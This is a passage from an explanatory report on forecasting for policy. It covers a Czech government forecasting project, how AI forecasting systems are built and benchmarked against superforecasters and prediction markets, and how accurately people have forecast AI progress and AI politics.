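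They therefore suggested adding forecasts to analysis that ministries had already contracted out. But they found that officials dislike having probabilities in only one chapter of a long document because it looks inconsistent, so they advised looking for issues that would get their own discussion and paper. This advice leaves few openings, since the team must already be working on the issue and plan to write about it separately. The refugee study avoided this problem by converting the forecast into scenarios, which officials already knew how to use, but the conversion lost the probabilities.

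Officials often asked about the distant future, and the organisers had to manage the partnerships actively to keep nearly every question from being long-term. Long-term forecasts may have larger effects if they change a strategy, but they give officials less reason to act now, and nobody can check them for years. Some topics yielded no workable question because the data did not exist or the outcome was too far off. In such cases the organisers advise against giving forecasters a poor substitute question.

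Cause and effect was another difficulty. A ministry with a forecast of how many people will be in debt next year still does not know which reform would reduce that number. The hypothetical hospital team had the same problem with its security audits. One of the organisers wrote in reply to a reader that working out how the policy variables affected one another might have deserved its own project.

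Partners responded very well to the forecasters' reasoning, and the organisers recommend three to ten pages of rationale and context for a handful of questions. Officials can check the reasoning against what their department knows and reuse it in a submission, even if the forecast probability never reaches the minister.

Much depended on finding curious officials who were comfortable thinking in probabilities. Approaching officials who had not asked for forecasts took a lot of work, and it could put them off forecasting altogether if they spent many hours developing questions that turned out to be of no practical use. Cheaper forecasts would not remove this risk, because the officials' time goes into the meetings.

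The results give the Federation of American Scientists' remedy only weak support. Officials chose the topics and helped write the questions, yet the organisers could not verify that most of them did anything with the answers. Uptake might have been lower without their involvement, but FORPOL had no questions written without officials for comparison.

### Forecasts for other clients

After the tournament, the organisers planned to separate two jobs that FORPOL had combined. They would use tournaments with attractive, short-term questions to find talented forecasters, and a standing team to answer the slower, less appealing questions that policymakers ask. That team now consists of several dozen of the most accurate and active people from OPTIONS and FORPOL.

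A later client, the Boris Nemtsov Foundation, wanted probabilities to accompany a set of scenarios for Russia in 2030. Czech Priorities' *Future scenarios concerning the Russian Federation* (2025) gave Ukraine a 12% chance of joining the European Union before 2031 and a 30% chance of signing a comprehensive peace treaty with Russia. Each forecast came with resolution criteria and about a page of reasons. The foundation's *Impact Study on Russia 2030 Futures* (2025) printed the percentages in boxes beside the scenarios, so its intended readers in the EU got both, unlike readers of the refugee study.

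Those readers also needed to see the forecast's criteria, because an official who saw only the probability might prepare for the wrong event. The team put a 25% chance on Russia annexing or otherwise incorporating at least part of Belarus. Its forecasters thought outright annexation unlikely, but the criteria also covered Belarus becoming part of Russia in practice without formal annexation, for example through Russian control of its security forces.

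The team was still active in November 2026. Its page on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Odborný Predikční Tým*, listed 72 questions, and those displayed had between 4 and 30 forecasters each. One was about whether the AI voice company ElevenLabs would reach a valuation of $30 billion, which concerns the AI industry but not AI policy. Several others covered figures that a Czech ministry might use in planning.

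| Question | Team's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly wage, first half of 2026 (crowns) | 50,900 | 50,647 |
| Women elected to municipal councils, 2026 | 17,800 | 17,810 |
| People aged 17 or under prosecuted for violent crime, 2025 | 1,211 | 1,303 |
| Cybercrime cases registered by police, 2025 | 18,800 | 21,137 |
| Suicides among people aged 19 or under, 2025 | 52 | 65 |

The forecasts for wages and women councillors were very close to the actual figures, but the team underestimated all three social problems, and there were about a quarter more suicides than it forecast. Three questions are too few to establish a bias. The page does not show how far ahead the team made these forecasts or whether any ministry had asked for them.

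## How does an AI forecaster reach a probability, and how accurate is it?

An AI forecaster works in a similar way to the Czech crowd but takes minutes instead of three weeks. The software gathers evidence, makes several separate forecasts and combines them into one probability. By late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months and can be researched in public sources. No system has been reliably more accurate than the price on a busy prediction market.

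*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of such a system. It describes a forecaster built by a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater and reports how much each step added to its accuracy. Newer systems share much of the design. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system from Cassi AI, which topped the institute's July 2026 table, generates sub-questions, runs searches, filters for relevant and recent material, collects forecasts from several models, and then has another model review their reasoning.

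### From a worry to a question

Suppose the hypothetical hospital team worries that AI will make cyberattacks worse. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The worry is too vague to score, so the team has to write down which events would count. Its first attempt might be: "Will a cyberattack on an English hospital trust's own computer systems in 2027 force the trust to cancel at least 1,000 appointments, and will a UK government body publicly confirm by 31 March 2028 that the attackers used AI?"

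This question has a clear answer, but it may not be the one the team needs. If attackers use AI and nobody confirms it, the question resolves as No even though patients have lost their appointments. Security audits would help against attacks with or without AI, so the team might do better to drop the condition about AI, or to ask both versions and compare the answers. The AIA Forecaster takes a yes-or-no question as given, so its users have to choose which version to ask.

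### Evidence and base rates

The system passes the question to several agents, each a language model that can run searches. An agent writes a query, reads the results and then decides what to look for next. Earlier systems only wrote a handful of queries at the start. Follow-up searches improved accuracy. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1230 with no search, 0.1174 with three fixed queries and 0.1140 when the agents could follow up what they found. With a weaker search provider, fixed queries were barely better than no search. Alur and colleagues think this partly explains why earlier studies found that searching didn't help.

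Search made far more difference on current events. In August 2025 the researchers ran the system on prediction markets that were still open, and 64 of them closed within days. The system scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. A language model's training data ends at a cut-off date, and outdated information can lead the model to make confident errors.

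The agents also look for a base rate. Developers encourage this through instructions such as those Metaculus gives its own test bots, which it reprinted in its analysis of the spring 2026 season. Before giving a probability, the bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No, and one way it could be Yes. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

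For the hospital question, an agent might find that attacks this large hit English trusts in four of the past ten years, and that governments confirmed the use of AI in a third of recent large attacks. Multiplying 40% by one third gives about 13%. The agent might then raise its forecast to 18% because of reports that criminal groups are adopting AI tools. Another agent could reasonably start from a different set of past cases, and much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from that choice.

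### Ten forecasts and a supervisor

A language model can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs. For example, it may miss an important article on one run and rely on a poor base rate on another. The AIA Forecaster therefore makes ten separate forecasts. Suppose the forecasts for the hospital question are 12, 15, 18, 18, 20, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40%, which average 22%.

Averaging is certain to help, in the sense that the average forecast always has a better Brier score than the ten forecasts have on average. If *p̄* is the average forecast and *o* the outcome, then

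average of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²

The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which measures how spread out they are. It is 0.0059 for these ten, so the average scores better than a randomly chosen run is expected to by that amount, whether or not the attack happens. Averaging gave a similar gain on ForecastBench, where a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. But averaging cancels only the errors on which the runs differ, so it can't remove an error that all ten take from the same mistaken news report.

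Another language model, the supervisor, then reads the ten sets of reasoning. In the hospital example, it might find that the two highest forecasts counted attacks on suppliers such as pathology laboratories, which the resolution criteria exclude. It runs further searches to settle such disagreements, then revises the forecast and rates its confidence in the revision. The system uses the revision only if that rating is high, and otherwise keeps the average. Suppose the supervisor revises the forecast to 18% with high confidence, so the system uses 18%.

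The supervisor seems to be useful because of its extra searches. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to choose the best of the ten forecasts, or to merge them without further research, the result was worse than a plain average. The models gave too much weight to outliers.

| Version of the AIA Forecaster | Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
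| Search, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| The same, with the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| The same, with a final correction | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median), for comparison | 0.1110 |

### Correcting the final number

The last step is a line of arithmetic, and it improved the score about three times as much as the supervisor did. Language models tend to hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that teaches chatbots to give answers people like. In one example, a model estimated that a 14-year-old swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then listed some remote possibilities and settled on 97%. Changing the instructions did little to cure this, so the system corrects the number afterwards with a method called Platt scaling:

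corrected probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), with *a* = √3 ≈ 1.73

The formula leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged and moves all others closer to 0% or 100%. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 85% becomes 95%. The researchers took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work because tuning it to their own test questions would have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

The correction lowers the hospital team's 18% to 7%, a large change from a formula that uses no information about hospitals. This matters if the team has agreed to act when the risk passes 5%, because the correction puts any forecast below about 15% under that threshold. The correction improves accuracy on average, but in the ForecastBench results most of the benefit came from forecasts that started between 20 and 40% or between 60 and 80%. There is much less evidence that it helps with unlikely events,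 where governments would set many of their thresholds. A team with a low threshold should ask for the uncorrected number too.

Without the correction, the AIA Forecaster would have scored slightly worse than the superforecasters. Human crowds also hedge, so a fair comparison would correct both sets of forecasts. Alur and colleagues tried this and found that their system stayed ahead even with the correction that suited the superforecasters best. However, the original gap of 0.0034 was small enough to be due to chance.

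### Training on past questions

The AIA Forecaster uses a general-purpose language model and gets its accuracy from the steps around that model. Mantic, a forecasting company, has also trained a model specifically to forecast. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* explains the method. It was published in March 2026 by Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service Mantic used.

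Mantic's search agents first gather evidence and summarise it. A second model then describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a weight, and estimates when the event would happen in each. For the hospital question, it might give a 70% weight to criminals carrying on much as now and a 30% weight to a powerful new tool spreading among them. If the chance of a qualifying attack by the deadline is 10% in the first scenario and 40% in the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%. (These numbers are also invented.) An official who disagrees with one of the weights can change it and see how much the answer changes, which would be hard to do with only the final probability.

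To train its prediction model, gpt-oss-120b, Mantic used another language model to generate about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The questions covered August 2024 to December 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's cut-off date, so Mantic had the answers but they were not in the model's original training data. The model made eight attempts at each question. The software scored every attempt with the Brier score and adjusted the model to make reasoning like that in the better attempts more likely. Developers also use this technique, called reinforcement learning, to train models to solve mathematics problems.

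Mantic then tested the model on unseen questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, using a scale on which 100 is perfect and 0 is the score for always answering 50%. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models tested. Without Mantic's research and scenario tools, training added only about three points. The trained model also made different mistakes from the others, which made it valuable when combined with them. The best mixture of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

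Models are harder to train on forecasting than on mathematics because the feedback is noisy. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that outcomes are uncertain and similar events are rare. If a model gives a 10% chance to something that had a 10% chance, it will still get a bad score one time in ten. A model can also score well on a yes-or-no question by luck or crude guessing, so training can reward bad reasoning. More questions help with the noise, but only if they are good. *Curating the Future*, a project that generated training questions from daily news, found that its models got worse when trained on the raw questions and improved only when the questions were carefully selected.

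### When later information leaks in

Testing a forecaster on past events is quick because the outcomes are already known, but it is easy to get wrong. The system may see information from after the date on which it is supposedly forecasting, which lets it look up the answer. Researchers call this leakage.

A model may have learned the outcome of a test question in training. Developers guard against this by using questions from after the model's training cut-off, but cut-off dates are approximate and sometimes unconfirmed. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for developers, warns that the only source for one popular model's cut-off is the model's own statements. The AIA Forecaster report gives two dates for its main model, although both fall before the test questions. *AlphaBet* (2026), another training project, instructs its model to treat the forecast date as today and to forecast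 "never from prior memory of how this event turned out". This instruction may help, but it cannot remove what the model has learned.

Search engines can also return information from after a date limit set by the user. Alur and colleagues asked one for information on a company's shares up to July 2024, and it returned an article showing the price from July 2025 in a box that updated automatically. Another search, about a chess player, returned the current version of a Wikipedia page, which included results from six months after the limit.

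To see how much this leakage mattered, the researchers had a language model check 4,411 search results and checked a sample by hand. They estimated that about 1.65% contained later information. Removing every suspicious result worsened the system's score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leakage probably does not explain its success. But with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, 17% of searches leaked, affecting 57% of the test questions, and the system appeared to forecast better than the prediction market those questions came from.

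Mantic later trained the same model. In its post, Mantic explains how it kept the answers out of the model's memory, but not how it kept them out of the research that the search agents supplied. Live tournaments don't have this problem, and Mantic has done well in them, but the tournament results in its post came from models without this training. The evidence for the training is therefore weaker than the evidence for Mantic's system as a whole.

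Leakage and small samples were two reasons that several 2024 claims of superforecaster-level AI did not hold up. Limiting the AI to an archive of old documents reduces the risk of leakage, and asking about events that have not happened yet removes it. Both main public tests now use such questions.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. It automatically generates dataset questions, such as whether a figure will be higher on a later date, from economic statistics, share prices, records of armed conflict and other sources. It takes market questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, including Metaculus and Polymarket. Entrants may use any tools. A new system must wait 50 days after submitting forecasts to appear on the main table.

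The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 report of likely parity on a statistical test of whether each AI system was less accurate than the superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least this much about 41% of the time by chance. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these gaps is convincing evidence that the superforecasters are better, but the tests don't prove that the AI systems are equally good either.

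AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary table that uses only those questions. This is expected, because software can look up a long data series and calculate how often it rises. Market questions more often involve unusual events that require judgment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 shortly after the current scale was introduced in March 2026. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

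Good Judgment, which sells forecasts from human superforecasters, disputes that this amounts to parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The objection is sound, although the company has an obvious interest in the outcome. Because the people and the newer systems answered different questions, the institute adjusts the comparison statistically, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a much better comparison.

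### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In its Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on the same new questions, released in weekly batches over about four months. Metaculus scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and awards points for outscoring other entrants. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes even more heavily than the Brier score does.

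Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won the Cup for the first time in summer 2026. According to de Neufville, on 20 August, late in the season, a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In the spring Cup, the highest-ranked AI had come third.

The win is a milestone, but it is weak evidence about which is better, because winning against many entrants over one season of questions takes luck as well as skill. De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match for this reason.

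Metaculus also runs a more controlled contest. It picks the ten best bots using one set of questions, then compares their combined forecast with that of ten professionals on a separate set. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The score is the average gap between the two teams, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
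|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A gap of 20 points is like giving the correct answer a 65% chance when the other team gives it 80%, while a gap of 0.26 is like giving it 79.8%. The bots went from far behind to almost level in about a year, and nothing in the earlier seasons suggested that this would happen. Good Judgment's article cited the professionals' "large margin" in July 2026, before Metaculus had published either of the last two results.

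Wilson found that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency could not get a professional-level forecast by averaging whatever AI tools it had.

In spring 2026 the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on numerical ones, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. There were only 21 continuous numerical questions, so the pattern may not last.

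### Comparison with prediction markets

A prediction market is harder to beat when many people trade on it, because anyone who spots an error in the price can profit by correcting it. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on 322 such markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five points in each market's life. The system scored 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, did slightly better than either, at 0.106. This suggests that the AI's forecasts contained some information missing from the market price, though the price was more accurate on its own.

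ForecastBench shows entrants the market price along with each market question, so a system can do well by repeating it. A newer study, Dominus (2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for some doing so by luck. Of those with enough results to test, 442 had done worse than they would have by copying the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Cassi's system leads the superforecasters on market questions, but both may be about as good as the market.

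*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a little-known group, Vaticinus Research, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and reached the conclusion in its title. It also found that larger models did no better. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added more than ten times as much information as the models. One round is very little evidence, but the result supports Good Judgment's suspicion that some AI forecasts just repeat market prices. It does not necessarily contradict Alur and colleagues, whose system did its own extensive research and had no access to the prices in most of their tests.

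Good Judgment also describes a test in which the *Financial Times* used an AI forecaster to predict US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its written reasons show that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. This is sensible when market prices are reliable, but an official who consults both the AI and the market may wrongly treat their forecasts as independent.

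If a question has a busy market, a policy team can read the price. AI forecasters would be most useful on the many policy questions that nobody trades on. Some evidence suggests they can manage without a price. On the 76 market questions in an early ForecastBench set, most of them presumably less busy than the markets above, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without seeing the price, against 0.096 for the price itself. But that test used past events and few questions.

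### What the tests leave out

All these results come from questions that test designers found convenient. Alur and colleagues note that ForecastBench includes questions about chess ratings, and that Metaculus has asked its bots about podcast rankings. Good Judgment complains that a database could settle even some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The overall score does not show whether a system forecasts parliamentary votes as well as it forecasts podcast rankings.

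The tests also mostly measure accuracy on near-term questions. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes some with deadlines as late as 2050, but it has existed only since 2024, and nobody can yet check a five-year forecast by a modern AI system. Officials in the Czech project often wanted to know about the distant future. Anyone who trusts an AI forecaster on those questions is extrapolating from its success over weeks and months.

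Accuracy is also hard to measure for rare events. One ForecastBench question was whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. No such disaster occurred, and a forecaster who had said 1% would have scored only 0.0024 better than one who had said 5%. Telling the two forecasters apart would take hundreds of similar questions, most of them about disasters that did not happen.

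Finally, the public tests tend to use questions on which evidence has been published. The AIA Forecaster did very poorly without search, which shows how much it depends on such evidence. A forecast about an unreleased AI model, or about another country's secret weapons programme, may depend on facts that appear in no article. People without access to those facts would struggle too. A ministry may hold confidential information that would change the answer, but unless it can give the system that information securely, the forecast will leave out some of what its officials know.

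## Can these tools answer the questions that AI policy turns on?

Most questions in the public tests ask whether something will happen within a few months. Officials who work on AI more often need to know what a policy would change, how fast AI will advance, or how likely a catastrophe is. An AI forecaster will give a number for any of these, but there is much less evidence that it is accurate. In simulated worlds, language models usually predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size wrong. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress in recent years. Nobody has found a good way to check forecasts of catastrophes.

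### What if we act?

As with the hospital team's security audits, even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead a minister about what a policy would do. Suppose a government is considering a rule that AI companies must let officials test new models before release, and wants to know whether the rule would prevent a serious accident. The speed of AI progress is a hidden factor here. Fast progress makes accidents more likely, and it also makes governments more likely to adopt the rule. The table sorts 200 equally likely futures by speed of progress and by whether the government adopts the rule. (The numbers are invented.)

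| | Futures with the rule | Accidents in them | Futures without the rule | Accidents in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Slow AI progress | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All futures | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The rule lowers the risk of an accident by ten percentage points when progress is fast and by five when it is slow. But an ideal forecaster would put the chance of an accident at 25% if the government adopts the rule and 16% if it doesn't, because governments mostly adopt it when progress is fast and accidents are more likely. A minister who took those figures as advice would reject the rule even though it reduces the risk.

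A causal forecast has to change the rule and leave the hidden factor alone. Progress is fast in half of the futures, so the calculation is:

With the rule: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

Without the rule: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The rule therefore cuts the risk by 7.5 points, whereas the conditional forecasts seemed to show an increase of nine.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI forecasters might do this calculation on a much larger scale. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would agree to forecast them one by one, but an AI could, at a higher cost. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. Somebody must still think of the right factors, and including a wrong one can make the estimate worse. Also, if the testing rule itself slows AI progress, a calculation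 that holds progress fixed will leave out part of the rule's benefit.

Several companies sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a page of instructions for customers, explains that its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. Officials can check this, because the overall probability must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each branch is. For the forecasts in the table, the overall probability is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 16%, or 20.5%. If a tool gave 25% and 16% for the branches but 30% overall, at least one answer would be wrong. But passing this check doesn't show that a forecast measures cause and effect, since the misleading pair in the table passes it too.

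It is unclear how good today's systems are even at ordinary conditional questions. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the institute had tested AI models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on questions without conditions, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a benchmark to measure the gap. Because this is a second-hand account of a test on old models, it justifies only caution about current ones.

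### Replaying the same world

Nobody can replay the real world under a different policy, but in a computer game a researcher can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 24 language models for the Forecasting Research Institute.

One of their simulators was Freeciv, a free strategy game based on *Civilization*. In each of eight games, they let five computer-controlled civilizations play to turn 60, then played the rest of the game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 300 of the replays, its true probability was about 30%. Each model read a report on the position at turn 60 and made a forecast. The researchers then revealed one fact about what happened later and asked the same question again.

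When the new fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move it so badly that their second forecasts were, on average, no better than their first. The average error was equivalent to missing the true probability by about 34 points, compared with about 12 for someone who knew the original probability and ignored the new fact. The game itself was probably part of the problem, because the models also did badly on ordinary questions about it. On questions with true probabilities between 5 and 95%, none beat a simple base rate.

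The Freeciv test covered only conditional forecasts, which predict what is likely given that something will happen. It did not cover causal forecasts, which predict the effects of making it happen. Lee, Merrill and colleagues tested causal forecasts by simulating an epidemic in four regions of 5,000 people. They told the models that on day 21 a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine that made infection 95% less likely at each exposure. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better.

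This is the most encouraging result on causal questions, but vaccination is an easy case. Textbooks explain how it works, and the question included the vaccine's strength. No one can give an AI forecaster the equivalent figure for a law on AI testing. Also, when the models forecast the same epidemics without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 did better than a specialist tool, the standard equations for the spread of disease.

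Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a causal test in Freeciv. They took saved games, changed one thing, such as a civilization's treasury or its attitude to its neighbours, and played on from both the changed and unchanged versions. They also made placebo changes, which should have had little or no effect. Eleven models had to predict how much difference each change would make. The researchers scored the predicted sizes like this:

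score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. Chance differences between replays limited the best achievable score to about 0.39. Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but nine of the eleven scored below −0.3, meaning their errors were at least 30% larger than if they had always predicted no effect.

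The main problem was that the models overreacted, changing their forecasts as much after a placebo edit as after a real one. A policy team could run a similar check for a few dollars by asking an AI forecaster how the risk of an accident would change if the government renamed its AI safety agency. If the forecast changes as much as it does for the real proposal, the team should ignore both forecasts.

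One of the better models scored 0.13 when the researchers gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and usual patterns. A policy team's equivalent of the manual would be good evaluations of similar policies, which exist for vaccination campaigns but hardly at all for AI regulation. Commercial forecasters may also do better than these tests suggest, because Lee, Merrill and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed and their models could not search for evidence. For now, a policy team has more reason to trust an AI forecaster on whether a measure would help than on how much it would help.

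### How fast will AI advance?

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which keeps one of the best records of what people expected from AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The surveys also go to superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

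Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared its forecasts and others with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

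| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
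| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and was arguing for a thesis, but he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

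Forecasts about mathematics missed by the most. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Problem. According to Bazir's summary of LEAP's survey of August and September 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030. This summer, top forecasters gave a 5% chance for 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

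A single miss at 5% doesn't prove the forecasting was bad, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Some of the experts Alexander cites deny that forecasters have a special problem with AI, because even sound methods sometimes give wrong answers. Todd's account of his own errors gives them some support. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued. All the forecasts in the table depended on whether the faster trend lasted, so five misses are much weaker evidence against the forecasters than five unrelated ones would be.

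This defence works best for a surprise that happens once, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a repeated one. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research group that measures AI systems by the length of software task they can complete. In January 2026, the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Cotra had already allowed for faster progress and forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, less than two months later, a new model was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra had underestimated progress before.

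Compounding growth may be part of the explanation. Todd writes that he had not appreciated how a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Language models make a similar mistake. Lee, Merrill and colleagues asked models to forecast quantities in Freeciv by giving a value that each had only a 25% chance of exceeding. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, the real value exceeded it 56% of the time. They found the same failure in forecasts of past US measles cases. There is little direct evidence of how well AI forecasters predict AI progress, because the best ones have been as good as superforecasters for less than a year. But a ministry shouldn't assume that replacing people with software removes the bias.

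It also cannot simply raise every forecast, because at least one prominent scenario was already too fast. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI systems that automate their own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%, which is still very fast progress.

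Forecasts based on benchmarks can also overstate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. So even when forecasters underestimate benchmark results, extrapolating from benchmarks can overestimate performance on real work. A labour ministry planning for lost jobs should ask about real work. A security agency may care more about the best result a well-funded attacker could get.

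### The politics of AI

A forecast of AI policy also has to predict how governments and the public will react. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who were good at predicting the technology have been much worse at predicting these reactions. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. But it also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, and neither happened as described. Similarly, *AI 2027* was roughly on track in its technical forecasts, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and they still compete independently.

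Nardo's explanation is that political questions can't be answered by extrapolating a trend. It is unclear, for example, whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, and both will increasingly affect how AI develops. The evidence comes mainly from two scenarios that share a writer, so it doesn't establish a general rule. But it is consistent with forecasters' track records. Superforecasters, who became known for predicting geopolitics, have done poorly on AI progress, and some people who predicted AI progress well have done poorly on politics. A policy team that wants to know whether a treaty will exist by the time a certain capability arrives needs forecasts of both politics and AI progress.

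A good political forecast may still miss the event that officials need to prepare for. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because the models were already out.

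### How likely is a catastrophe?

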